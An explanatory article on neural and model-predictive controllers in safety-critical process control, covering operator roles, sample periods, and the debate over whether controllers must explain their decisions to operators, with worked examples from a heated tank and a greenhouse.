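# Neural controllers and human operators in safety-critical control

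## Neural controllers and the operator's place in the control loop

A neural controller uses a trained neural network to run part of a machine or plant. The network either chooses the action, such as opening a valve slightly or turning off a heater, or predicts what each possible action would do so that a conventional program can choose one. Neural controllers are a type of learned controller, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. Engineers have tried neural controllers on chemical plants, greenhouses, cooling systems and vehicles, where people used to set the controls by hand or with much simpler automation.

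The operator's future role is disputed. An operator might work alongside the controller, understanding it and overruling it when it goes wrong, or the controller might take over the operator's job. One argument holds that if people are to stay in the loop, the controller must first be explainable, since nobody can sensibly overrule a decision they can't follow. Whether that is right depends a good deal on where in the plant the network sits and how often it acts.

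### A heated tank

In a hypothetical tank, an electric heater of up to 100 kilowatts warms water that flows in at 20 °C and about 25 litres a minute, and a valve at the bottom lets the water out. The tank holds 1,500 litres when the level is 1.5 metres. Users downstream want water at 60 °C, and the temperature must never exceed 75 °C. The level must stay above 0.5 metres, where the heater would start to emerge from the water and burn out, and below 2 metres, where the tank would overflow.

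At the normal flow the heater needs about 70 kilowatts, so someone could set it to 70 and leave it there. This works until the inflow changes. If the inflow stops and the outlet valve closes to maintain the water level, the same 70 kilowatts warm the standing water by two-thirds of a degree a minute, and nothing stops the temperature from rising.

A feedback loop controls the tank's temperature and level. A thermometer and a level gauge measure them. A controller compares the measurements with their target values, or *setpoints* (here 60 °C and 1.5 metres), and works out what to change. It sends the result to the actuators, the heater and the outlet valve, which adjust the temperature and level. The instruments then measure again, and the cycle repeats. The time between one control decision and the next is the *sample period*. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same chain of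 sensor, controller, setpoint and actuator in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial control systems.

### The layers of a plant

Real plants divide this work among several layers. At the bottom are local loops, most of them following a rule called PID, for proportional–integral–derivative. As Schöning and Pfisterer (2023), in *Safe and Trustful AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, explain, the rule responds to the present error, the past error and the error to come:

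u = K_P · e + K_I · ∫e dt + K_D · de/dt

Here u is the action and e is the setpoint minus the measurement. If the tank is at 58 °C, e is 2 degrees, and with K_P at 10 kilowatts per degree the first term contributes 20 kilowatts. The second term builds up for as long as the error lasts and eventually supplies the steady 70 kilowatts. The third reduces the heat when the temperature is rising fast. An engineer tunes three numbers and has a fair idea what each does. But PID does badly on strongly nonlinear processes and can overshoot its setpoint.

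A distributed control system sends setpoints to the local loops, collects their data and displays it in the control room. Supervisory optimisation sits above this system and works over longer time scales. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes a top layer that picks the most economic setpoints every few hours or days, a supervisory controller that steers the plant towards them, and local loops that carry out the controller's instructions within seconds. On the tank, the top layer might choose 57 °C tonight because electricity is expensive. The supervisory controller then plans how to reach that temperature, and the PID loop adjusts the heater.

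The independent safety layer consists of alarms, interlocks and shutdown systems that work whatever the controller does. For example, an alarm might sound in the control room at 68 °C, and at 75 °C a second thermometer with its own switch would cut the heater. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants call the shutdown part a safety instrumented system. NIST notes that engineers often keep it independent so that a failure of the ordinary control system can't disable it, though some newer designs let the two communicate.

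The operator's role is mostly between the alarm and the shutdown. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, writes that when a disturbance pushes a continuous chemical plant outside what its automatic layers assume, handling it is still mostly the control room staff's job. A network that controls a heater or a valve in such a plant may therefore be replacing a PID loop that took over from the operator long ago.

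### Three places for a neural network

A network can be the *policy*, the rule that maps the measured state of the plant to an action:

u = π(x)

For the tank, x is the pair (level, temperature), u is the pair (valve opening, heater power), and π is the network. Given a level of 1.5 metres and a temperature of 58 °C, the network might output a valve opening of 40 per cent and a heater power of 85 kilowatts. It contains no plan to inspect and no list of rejected alternatives, only numbers set by training. A PID rule is also a policy, but a very simple one, with three numbers per loop where a network may have many thousands.

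Engineers commonly train such a policy by reinforcement learning, usually in a simulator. The network repeatedly controls a simulated tank. It gains reward for keeping the tank near 60 °C, loses some for wasting electricity and loses a lot for crossing a limit. After each batch of runs, the training program adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that led to more reward. Alternatively, engineers can use imitation learning, in which the network learns to copy an existing controller or a human operator.

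A network can instead be the *predictive model inside an optimiser*, usually model predictive control (MPC). Every minute, say, MPC takes the current level and temperature and searches over possible heater and valve settings for the next half hour. The network predicts where each sequence of settings would take the tank. MPC picks the sequence that best meets the objective while staying inside the limits, applies only its first step, and repeats this a minute later with new measurements. One can still write u = π(x), since a state goes in and an action comes out, but π is now the whole procedure of predicting, comparing and choosing. People write the objective and the limits, which anyone can read, and training produces the predictive model.

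(A network can also tune a PID loop, which sits awkwardly beside these two. Schöning and Pfisterer point out that if the network does this once, before start-up, engineers can put the resulting controller through the standard safety evaluation. If it keeps retuning while the tank runs, the loop's behaviour depends on the network from minute to minute, and it has most of what makes a neural controller hard to check.)

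Finally, a network can be a *language model that describes another controller's decision*. Suppose an ordinary MPC turns the heater down to 40 kilowatts. The language model reads the log and writes that the inflow has dropped, and less cold water needs less heat. A wrong explanation would change what the operator believes and perhaps what the operator does next, but it wouldn't directly change anything in the tank. Adding such a language model to a conventional controller doesn't make the controller neural. Alhazmi reports that language models have entered process engineering mostly in roles outside the feedback loop, such as tuning controllers, explaining faults and planning offline.

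The network's place in the control loop matters, though, rather than its type. Alhazmi also put language models in the policy's place, on a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have long used as a test problem. The models could change nine setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops or start approved procedures, but they couldn't operate valves directly. With the basic loops alone, the plant tripped a safety interlock in 15 of 39 simulated two-day runs. With a language model supervising, it tripped in 3 of 156 runs across four model configurations, so the models clearly helped. But conventional control with all its loops switched on never tripped in its 39 runs and made more product. The supervising model also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where it should have done nothing.

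### Advisory, supervised, unattended

Any of these controllers can run with more or less human involvement. In *advisory mode*, the controller proposes an action and an operator decides whether to carry it out. For example, the controller might propose setting a heater to 85 kilowatts, but the setting doesn't change until someone presses a button. In *supervised mode*, the controller acts by itself while an operator watches and can stop or overrule it. In *unattended mode*, it acts with no person assigned to watch each decision, though someone may review the logs later.

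The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, makes much the same distinctions in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027. The plan has one level for recommendations that a human vets and carries out, one for machine decisions under human oversight, and one for operation without human intervention or oversight. Systems that rely less on people may need more regulatory scrutiny.

Common usage is looser. The US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use "human-in-the-loop" for two different arrangements in their December 2025 guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. In one, the system makes recommendations and staff put them through the plant's normal process for approving changes. In the other, the system changes the control logic itself, and engineers add points at which a person can step in. These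 are advisory and supervised mode, respectively. NIST applies the phrase to a third arrangement, a monitoring system with no automatic link between sensor and actuator, where a person reads the measurement and acts on it.

In advisory mode, an explanation arrives before the action and can change it. In supervised mode, the operator must first notice which of many actions to review, and even a good explanation of each one may not help with that.

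"Replace" is also ambiguous, because it can mean replacing an operator's task or replacing the operator. *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (2026) sets out a scale of automation for particle accelerators. At the level called high automation, all the major procedures run by themselves, and the operators mainly start and supervise them. Automation has replaced their old task but not the operators themselves. A scale of this kind doesn't show whether as many operators are still needed.

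The two meanings are connected. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They also want every AI-enabled process to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. On the tank, the fallback might be the old PID loop or an operator who remembers how to run the heater by hand. A plant that replaces only the task may find after some years that none of its operators can still do this.

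### What the sample period allows

Advisory mode is available only when the operator has time to review each proposal. Suppose the tank's operator needs two minutes to look at the trends, think and approve a proposal. If the controller decides once a second, another 120 decisions come due during those two minutes. If it decides once a minute, the operator is always behind and faces 480 approvals in an eight-hour shift. If it decides every fifteen minutes, there are 32 approvals in a shift, which is a normal workload.

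However, a slower controller can respond too late. Suppose the operator has just approved full power with the water at 60 °C, and then the inflow stops and the outlet closes. The heater warms the standing water by just under one degree a minute, so the water reaches the 75 °C limit in a little under 16 minutes. The next decision comes after 15 minutes and approval takes two more, so the safety switch cuts the heater before the decision is approved.

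For heater power, then, there may be no sample period that is both long enough for the operator and short enough for the tank. Control can instead be split between the layers. A PID loop holds the temperature second by second, and the operator approves changes to the setpoint, which can wait. NIST notes more generally that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably, which makes automatic controllers necessary.

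The timings in the simulated chemical plant fit this pattern. Alhazmi had the local loops act every 36 seconds and kept supervisory decisions at least 15 minutes apart. Of the two, only the supervisory interval gives a person time to check each move. The controller in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) falls between them; it ran a real industrial energy system with one decision every 180 seconds. An operator could read any one of those decisions before the next arrived, but reading all 160 in a shift would be much harder, so in practice this is supervised mode.

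Even a comfortable sample period only guarantees time to review actions one at a time. In one of Alhazmi's runs, a language model responded to a disturbance that would have settled by itself with five actions over five and a half hours. Each action was admissible when checked alone, but together they started a slow swing in the levels downstream, and a vessel drained to its low-level trip almost seven hours after the last action. A program checked these actions, but an operator who approves actions one at a time could also miss their combined effect.

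### What counts as safety-critical

Safety-critical control is control in which a wrong action can injure people or cause major damage. Whether control is safety-critical depends on its use, not on the type of controller. If a heated tank holds water for rinsing crates, a bad decision can ruin the heater and wet the floor, but the same decision can burn someone if the tank holds a flammable solvent. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* (2025), sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, agreed that one action can be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophic failure in another.

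By this definition, a greenhouse or an office cooling plant is usually not safety-critical, though a cooling plant that serves a hospital would be different. NIST lists comfort, energy use and maintenance costs among the main concerns of building automation, and a greenhouse controller that performs badly for a night mostly damages the crop. A greenhouse can show that a network holds a temperature for a whole season, or that growers read its explanations and act on them, but not that an operator would catch a dangerous action in time, because hardly any of the actions are dangerous.

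Negative findings from a greenhouse are more likely to apply to a control room than positive ones. If growers can't use an explanation when the air warms slowly and a mistake ruins some tomatoes, there is little reason to expect a control-room operator to do better with an alarm sounding and a few minutes to act.

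## The greenhouse controller and the argument that explanation comes first

Ramesh Arvind Naagarajan, a researcher in Chemnitz, Germany, works on systems that explain greenhouse controllers to growers. In September 2025 Naagarajan published a short essay, *Why LLMs need to explain themselves*. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots.) Naagarajan writes that people have argued for ten years about whether neural networks belong near safety-critical control, but that the important question is whether the networks can work in the loop alongside people, not whether they can replace people. Naagarajan calls this "an explainability question first".

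A controller acts every sample period, and the people around it keep intervening by overriding it, retuning it, and switching it off when something feels wrong. Naagarajan therefore counts these people as part of the control loop, and explanation as the channel that keeps them and the controller coordinated. On this view, explanation has the same standing as observability (discussed below) or robustness margins, which measure how far the real plant can differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable.

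### What the greenhouse system does

The essay draws on *Enhancing greenhouse management with interpretable AI* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2025), which presents a system for growers who struggle to understand model predictive control (MPC). The MPC makes the decisions. A companion paper, *Automated analysis and textual summarization of time-varying references* (2025), describes such a controller for a tomato greenhouse, with a model fitted to a facility at Humboldt University of Berlin. The controller uses the weather forecast and energy price to plan temperature, humidity and CO2 for a high yield at low cost within set bounds. It then sends the greenhouse's local controller a setpoint for every five minutes of the day. The work used simulated plans, which the MPC computed from weather that the facility's station recorded in 2011.

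A grower can ask Naagarajan and Streif's system why the controller did something. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant material and gives it to a language model along with the question. According to Naagarajan's August 2025 post, *How we made greenhouse controllers explain themselves*, the language model works from the optimiser's records and a knowledge graph. The records are the active constraints (the limits the plan has reached), the multipliers (how much the cost would change if a limit moved slightly) and each step's contribution to the cost. The knowledge graph maps how vents, lights, plants and humidity affect each other, and is used to rule out physically impossible explanations.

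Suppose a grower asks why the heating went down at two in the afternoon. The records might show that the planned temperature reaches its upper limit of 26 °C at three, and that raising this limit by one degree would improve the result by 40 cents. The language model explains this in a sentence or two and shows the numbers beside it.

Naagarajan and Streif report that their method improved BERTScore by 12.1% over baseline methods. BERTScore measures how closely a generated text resembles a reference text, such as an expert's explanation. As Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, describe it, a language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers that depends on its context. For each of the m words in the generated text, a program finds the most similar word in the reference, and it averages these similarities s:

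P = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

P is the precision. Recall, R, is calculated from the words of the reference instead, and the usual overall score is 2PR/(P + R). On the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, the metric matched human judgements more closely than older metrics did.

It is a poor test of whether an explanation is true, though. Suppose the reference sentence is "The heating went down because the temperature was near its limit", and the language model writes "humidity" instead of "temperature". Ten of the eleven words still match. If each of them scores 1 and the wrong word scores 0.7, precision is 10.7/11, or about 0.97. (The real figure would be a little lower, because changing one word also shifts the numbers for its neighbours.) The grower gets a wrong explanation that scores almost as well as a right one. A gain of 12.1% suggests that the system's answers came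 closer to the references in wording and content, but doesn't show how many of them named the right limit.

There is even less evidence that the explanations help growers. In the August post, Naagarajan describes sitting with growers while they used the system and reports that "they trusted it. They argued with it", and that they sometimes won the argument. This is an anecdote, with no number of growers, set tasks or comparison group. Trust is also weak evidence that explanations help. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which people reported about as much trust when given empty explanations as when given real ones. The arguments are more encouraging, because they suggest that the growers were checking the answers.

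Naagarajan concedes the point in a December 2025 post, *Evaluating explanations*, and leaves testing whether explanations help operators do their job to future work. Researchers skip this test most often, because it needs real operators, real tasks and a measured outcome such as decision time or the detection of planted faults.

### The argument and its premises

The essay's argument runs roughly as follows:

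1. Operators override, retune and switch off controllers, so they are part of the control loop.
2. They do this well only if their picture of the controller is right.
3. Explanation keeps that picture right.
4. So explanation is a requirement of the control loop, like observability.

Ranjan and Kaisare point out in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* that operators in a chemical plant are ultimately responsible for the process and can turn off any controller whose moves look suspect. They cite *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, on why operators switch MPC off. Commonly, its move differed from the one they would have made, or they didn't understand it and went back to familiar manual control. Forbes and colleagues add that many industries need more usable controllers rather than better algorithms. All this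 fits Naagarajan's account well.

Whether operators need to understand the controller correctly depends on the intervention. If the water in the heated tank is at 72 °C and climbing with the heater at full power, the operator should turn the heater down without needing to know why the controller left it on. Understanding the controller matters more when it does something odd. Ranjan and Kaisare note that an MPC move can look wrong to an operator but be correct, and that after a failure its moves can be completely inappropriate. An operator who sees only the plant may be unable to tell the two cases apart. Explanation may therefore do more to stop operators from switching off a good controller than to make them stop a dangerous one, but the essay's warning is mostly about accidents.

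Explanation is also only one way to form a correct picture of the controller. A grower who has watched it for two seasons can often predict it without asking. Training helps, and so does a plain list of known limits, such as the model not accounting for an open door. A better display can help too. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, found that operators of MPC had to work from tables of numbers spread over several pages, which didn't support monitoring or diagnosis. They redesigned the display around the operators' tasks, without using a language model, and they argue that such a design can help people better understand how the automation works.

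If "explanation" is defined broadly enough to include displays, training courses and track records, the claim that explanation keeps the operator's understanding accurate becomes true almost by definition. It is then no longer a reason to prefer the kind of system that Naagarajan builds.

Some direct evidence from medicine suggests that explanations of single decisions help people judge when to overrule a system. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, who gave radiologists an AI system that looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with an overlay marking the areas behind each prediction than with the system alone. They followed the system more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. The argument depends on this effect, but the radiologists were judging still images, while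 a control operator has to judge a process that keeps changing.

If all the premises hold, explanation is necessary for good supervision, but so are working sensors, enough time, the authority to intervene and the skill to run the plant by hand. Putting explainability first requires the further claim that it is the condition most often missing or the hardest to meet. That claim has some support in the case of MPC, which some operators switched off because they couldn't follow it, but the essay offers no comparable evidence for neural controllers.

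Naagarajan also assumes that a person should stay in the loop. The premises describe what operators do now, and Naagarajan sets aside the question of whether to replace them. If a plant ran more safely unattended, the controller's explanations would be for maintenance engineers and accident investigators, who could wait until the next morning for them.

### The four demands on an explanation

Naagarajan asks four things of any explanation in a control loop: latency, faithfulness, grounding and testability.

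Latency means that the explanation must arrive in time. The essay calls an explanation useless if it takes 30 seconds to arrive and the sample period is one minute. That seems too strict, because a grower who learns after 30 seconds why the vents are closing can still stop them, and the reason may hold for the next hour. If setpoints are five minutes apart, a 30-second delay is no problem. But on the heated tank, where a PID loop might adjust the heater every second, the same delay would make the explanation useless, because about thirty later actions would already have replaced the one it described.

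An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the action. Suppose the MPC turns the heating down because the plan has reached its upper temperature limit, but the language model gives the fluent, plausible explanation that the controller is saving energy. A grower who wants a warmer afternoon might then tell the controller to give energy savings less priority, which would change nothing because the temperature limit would still apply. Naagarajan considers such an explanation worse than none because it gives the grower a wrong idea of the plant.

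Grounding is about where the explanation comes from. If a general chatbot is asked why the vents opened at noon, without any data from the optimiser, it may answer that vents open to cool the crop. Even if that was the reason today, the chatbot was right by luck, because it would have given the same answer if the MPC had opened them to let out moisture.

Testability rules out statements that fit any action, such as "the controller is balancing the needs of the crop". Naagarajan's example of a good explanation is that the controller turned the heater down because predicted humidity was about to reach its upper limit. According to the essay, this can be checked because it is either true or false in the optimisation problem.

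The records show whether predicted humidity was close to the limit, but not whether the controller turned the heater down because of it. To check that, someone has to remove the limit, solve the problem again and see whether the heater stays up in the new plan. The example might well fail this test. Cooler air holds less moisture, so turning a heater down usually raises relative humidity, and a controller near the upper limit would be more likely to turn the heater up. A knowledge graph ought to catch this sort of mistake.

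Naagarajan concludes from the four demands that several popular methods are inadequate. SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to an output, fails on faithfulness because it approximates a different model. A language model given only a good prompt fails on grounding. Attention maps, which show the parts of the input that a network weighted most, fail on testability because nothing connects those parts to a constraint.

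The December post is milder about SHAP, which Naagarajan still uses as one diagnostic among several. It proposes testing whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input in a way that should matter according to the explanation, then checking whether the output changes as predicted. Any method, including SHAP, can pass or fail this test, so failing it is a better reason to reject a method than the fact that the method approximates. The post also requires explanations to be stable. If the controller acts nearly identically in two nearly identical situations, the explanations shouldn't contradict each other, or operators will learn to ignore them.

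Naagarajan recommends combining a language model that reads from the optimiser with a knowledge graph that limits what the model can talk about and a verifier that checks every explanation against the optimisation problem before a person sees it. The essay presents the 2025 greenhouse system as a prototype and predicts that the design will also work for district heating, trains and fuel cells. The paper's abstract and the August post describe the retrieval and the knowledge graph but mention no verifier. The verifier matters because, without it, meeting the four demands depends on the language model making no mistakes.

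### Is explanation like observability?

A system is observable if one can work out its internal state from its measured outputs. Take a greenhouse at night with the heater off. Its state is the air temperature a and the floor temperature f, and over five minutes they change like this:

a(next) = 0.8 · a + 0.2 · f

f(next) = f

The air drifts towards the temperature of the floor, which is so heavy that its temperature hardly changes. Each new air temperature is 0.8 times the previous one plus 0.2 times the floor temperature. The only thermometer is in the air, and it reads 20 °C and then 19 °C, so the floor must be at (19 − 0.8 · 20)/0.2 = 15 °C. The system is observable because we can calculate the floor temperature from two air readings without measuring it.

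If the thermometer is on the floor instead, it reads 15 °C every time, whether the air is at 20 °C or 30 °C. No number of readings can distinguish the two cases, so the system is no longer observable. Engineers can check this in advance by writing how each reading depends on the state as a row of a matrix. For the air thermometer the rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), with determinant 0.2. For the floor thermometer they are (0, 1) and (0, 1), with determinant 0, which means that part of the state cannot be determined from the readings.

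For an explanation, the hidden state would be the controller's reason, and the output would be the text on the screen. The equivalent test might be whether the text differs whenever two reasons call for different responses from the grower. "Heating reduced to optimise conditions" fails if it appears both when the plan has reached the temperature limit and when electricity is expensive, because the grower can't tell whether to raise the limit or wait for a cheaper hour.

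Researchers have already developed such tests for displays. In *Immediate Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Application to User-Interface Design*, Oishi, Hwang and Tomlin call a system immediately observable if the user can determine its current mode from the current display and the last or next event. They also require that the user can uniquely predict the next mode. In their example, a pilot who sees the word "FLARE" on a cockpit panel knows that the aircraft is following a path to a smooth touchdown. *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems* (2020) gives a related measure of how many dimensions of a system's state a user could reconstruct and predict from a given display.

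So the comparison can be made exact, at least for the information on the screen, but it leaves out the person reading it. A program that estimates the floor temperature always does the arithmetic, but a tired grower may read an informative sentence and draw the wrong conclusion. An experiment could test for this by showing operators the explanation, asking them what the controller will do if the limit rises by two degrees, and comparing their answers with what it does. Ranjan and Kaisare's set-up could host such a study. It simulates two reactors and a separator under MPC, shows the operator a control-room display and logs every keystroke and mouse movement.

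Engineers don't insist on complete observability, either. They worry about hidden states that can grow. With the thermometer on the floor, the air temperature is hidden, but it settles towards 15 °C by itself, so the missing information soon stops mattering. By the same reasoning, operators could do without explanations for most of a controller's decisions and need them only where a misunderstanding would get worse over time. This requirement is weaker than Naagarajan's and probably more practical.

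### The network is the narrator

In the greenhouse system, an optimiser chooses the setpoints and a neural network writes the explanations. The same is true of a later framework from this line of work, *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), in which the language model only writes up evidence that other programs have assembled. Despite the essay's title, the LLM is explaining another program rather than itself. This is much easier because the limits, costs and multipliers already exist as numbers in that program's records.

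Other researchers have used neural networks as the controllers. In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), the controllers for a real greenhouse set-up included MPC, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and a language model. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes language-model controllers for an acrylic box of 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres, with a live plant, a 100-watt heater and fans. If a trained policy turned such a heater down, there would be no active constraint to report as the reason. A language model could write out a reason before it acted, but that reason might not be what determined the action.

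MPC with a neural predictive model falls in between. In the hybrid-modelling study, an LSTM, a type of network for time-series data, was one of the two best predictors of the greenhouse's temperature. If an optimiser uses an LSTM, the grower can be told that it acted because the predicted temperature reached the limit, but not why the network predicted that temperature. If the prediction is wrong, this explanation accurately describes the decision but still misleads the grower about the greenhouse.

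The essay's conclusion about neural networks in safety-critical control therefore needs a separate defence. Neural controllers may need explanations even more than optimisers do, because they keep no such records, but that doesn't show that anyone can provide those explanations. If nobody can, the argument becomes a reason to keep neural controllers out of plants where operators must be able to overrule them.

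### Demonstrated reliability and readable models

Much of the wider debate over explanation is about medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that demonstrated reliability should count for more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer recurs, until trials showed it was false. London calls always preferring simpler models, even when they are less accurate, "simply a lethal prejudice". He thinks regulators should allow a system for the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

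For a controller this would mean long trials, a published failure rate and a clear statement of the conditions the trials covered. The position is attractive, but it fits process control less well than drugs. London has in mind fields where people know little about causes, and treats structural engineering as a field where experts can and do give explanations. The physics of heat and moisture in a greenhouse is more like structural engineering, although crop growth is more like medicine. Processes also move outside the conditions covered by trials. Ranjan and Kaisare note that operators sometimes run a process in ways that the MPC's designers never accounted for. A good record from other conditions is little help then, and the operator's judgement matters most.

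Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply to London that accuracy benefits patients only if doctors respond well to the system's output. Doctors may ignore an accurate system they can't make sense of, so a less accurate one they understand could do more good. The operators who switched off MPC are a fair industrial example.

A review of the medical arguments, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. The review's case is strongest where the system acts on its own, which fits poorly with Naagarajan's argument that explanation is needed because an operator is present.

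Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read directly, instead of trying to explain models they can't. An explanation produced by a second model can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are. Even an explanation that matches every prediction can misstate the reason. For example, it might attribute a model's predictions of rearrest to race when the model uses age and criminal record, because race correlates with both in the data.

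Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. A three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and interpreting the results led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data. Both examples are predictions from tables of meaningful features, so they don't show that a readable rule would control a strongly nonlinear process as well as a network. The simplest readable rule, PID, does badly on such processes.

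Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring disagree with Rudin and argue that an approximate explanation can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false, and in a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, post-hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. An operator who can make such predictions has useful knowledge of the controller. But Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also report studies in which explanations led people to check the machine's output less, or made people and the machine perform worse together than they did without an explanation.

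MPC is close to what Rudin recommends, since anyone can read its objective and its limits. Operators still switched it off because they couldn't follow its moves, and Forbes and colleagues noted that people used to single loops sometimes struggled to understand it, especially in large systems. A readable model removes the risk that a separate explanation is false, but the operator on shift may still need a person or a program to identify which of several hundred limits caused the latest move.

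## Explaining an optimising controller: tests on a greenhouse, a building and a chemical process

In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Zühal Wagner and Stefan Streif describe a program they built to look for the limit behind an MPC action. (Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation.) For each action, the program gathers evidence from three sources and selects a main reason, which a language model then writes up for the operator. They tested the program on a greenhouse, a building and a chemical process.

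### The problem the controller solves

At each decision, the controller takes the measured state of the plant, x_meas, and a forecast d of outside conditions. It then looks for the sequence of actions u with the lowest total cost over the next H steps:

minimise Σ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) + ℓ_T(x_H), summing over k = 0, …, H − 1

subject to x₀ = x_meas

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ)

g(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ) ≤ 0 and g_T(x_H) ≤ 0

Here f is the model that predicts the next state, ℓ is the cost of one step, ℓ_T assigns a value to the final state, and g and g_T contain the limits. In the greenhouse, x consists of the air temperature, CO2, humidity and crop mass, and u sets the vents, CO2 supply, heating and cooling. Each step lasts 15 minutes. As usual in MPC, the controller carries out only the first action, u₀.

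The greenhouse has hard and soft temperature limits. The air must stay between 14 and 30 °C, and g enforces this. Growers prefer 18 to 26 °C. The plan may leave that range, but doing so adds a penalty to ℓ.

LIME and SHAP explain the MPC's actions badly because those actions depend on a forecast. LIME makes many small changes to a model's inputs, records how the output changes and fits a linear formula to the results, which gives each input a score. Suppose a greenhouse is at 22 °C with an upper limit of 25 °C, and sunshine is forecast to push the temperature to 28 °C in three steps. The MPC starts cooling immediately. On a cloudy day with the same readings, it wouldn't. A score based on current readings can't explain this difference, because the readings are the same on both days.

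Adding the forecast to LIME's inputs would probably give the coming sunshine a high score. That would help, but the grower still wouldn't learn which limit the greenhouse was at risk of breaking or how hot it would have become without the cooling.

### Evidence from the optimiser

The first source of evidence is the optimiser's multipliers, which the earlier greenhouse system also used. They are called KKT multipliers after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, who worked out the conditions that an optimal solution must satisfy. Each limit gets one multiplier, λ. Imagine that heating a greenhouse overnight at level u, between 0 and 1, costs 20u euros and brings the morning temperature to 15 + 5u °C, which must be at least 18 °C. In the form used above, the limit is

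g(u) = 18 − (15 + 5u) = 3 − 5u ≤ 0

The cheapest solution is u = 0.6, at 12 euros. At the optimum, the slope of the cost plus λ times the slope of the limit must be zero, so 20 − 5λ = 0 and λ = 4. Each degree of the limit therefore adds 4 euros to the bill. If the grower lowers the limit to 17 °C, u falls to 0.4 and the bill falls to 8 euros. If the limit were 14 °C, the heater would stay off, the limit would have no effect on the plan and λ would be 0.

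A positive multiplier therefore means that the plan has reached the limit and that relaxing the limit would lower the plan's cost. A zero multiplier doesn't show whether the plan has reached the limit. If the limit were exactly 15 °C, for example, the plan would reach it with the heater off, and relaxing it would not lower the cost. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif estimate that such limits occur in 3 to 5% of convex problems (roughly, those in which every local optimum is also a global one). In nonlinear problems, the multipliers describe only the solution the solver found, which may not be the best one.

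Engineers already use multipliers to explain MPC in industry. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, call them shadow prices. A multiplier identifies the limit but not the actuator that is holding the plant at it, so they split each multiplier into contributions from the actuators and match every active limit with one of them. They did this for every minute of a 200-day period on an industrial controller with 30 actuator variables, and three pairings per variable covered more than 99% of what they saw. An operator who knows that steam normally controls a column's product purity can notice when the steam is suddenly paired with the column's pressure drop, which may mean the column is flooding.

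Multipliers for different limits have different units, such as euros per degree and euros per percentage point of humidity, and Siang and O'Connor warn that comparing them without scaling is meaningless. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* scales them using a cut-off for each kind of limit. The program ignores multipliers below their cut-off, since these may be numerical noise, and divides each of the others by its cut-off. It then treats the limit with the largest result as the most likely cause.

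This doesn't work for the greenhouse's preferred range, because the 18 °C limit is only a penalty in the cost function and so has no multiplier. Instead, the program ranks the penalties by how steeply they rise and tests the steepest first by solving the problem again without it.

### Evidence from physics and past data

The second source is a knowledge graph, in which arrows with plus or minus signs show which quantities raise or lower others. Sunlight raises temperature, for example, and opening the vents lowers humidity if the air outside is drier. The program follows the arrows forward from the forecast to find which limits are at risk of being broken, and backward from a limit to find what is pushing the system towards it. Building such a graph by hand takes one to two weeks. A program that extracted arrows from a building's equations got 83% of them right but found only 45% of those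 it should have.

The third source is PCMCI, an algorithm for time-lagged causal discovery. It searches three months of records for conditions up to 12 hours before an action that still help predict it after accounting for the other recorded variables. In the greenhouse, it found that the outdoor temperature affects the heating two hours later. When someone asks about a heating decision, the program checks whether the outdoor temperature two hours earlier was more than two standard deviations from its average. If so, it counts this as support.

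Such a link is easy to misread. Methods for finding causes in records usually assume that nothing important is missing from them. For example, in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, Runge extends PCMCI for cases where no unrecorded variable drives two of the recorded ones. In practice, researchers can seldom check the result, because real data very rarely come with a known causal graph (Mogensen, Rathsman and Nilsson, 2024, *Causal discovery in a complex industrial system*).

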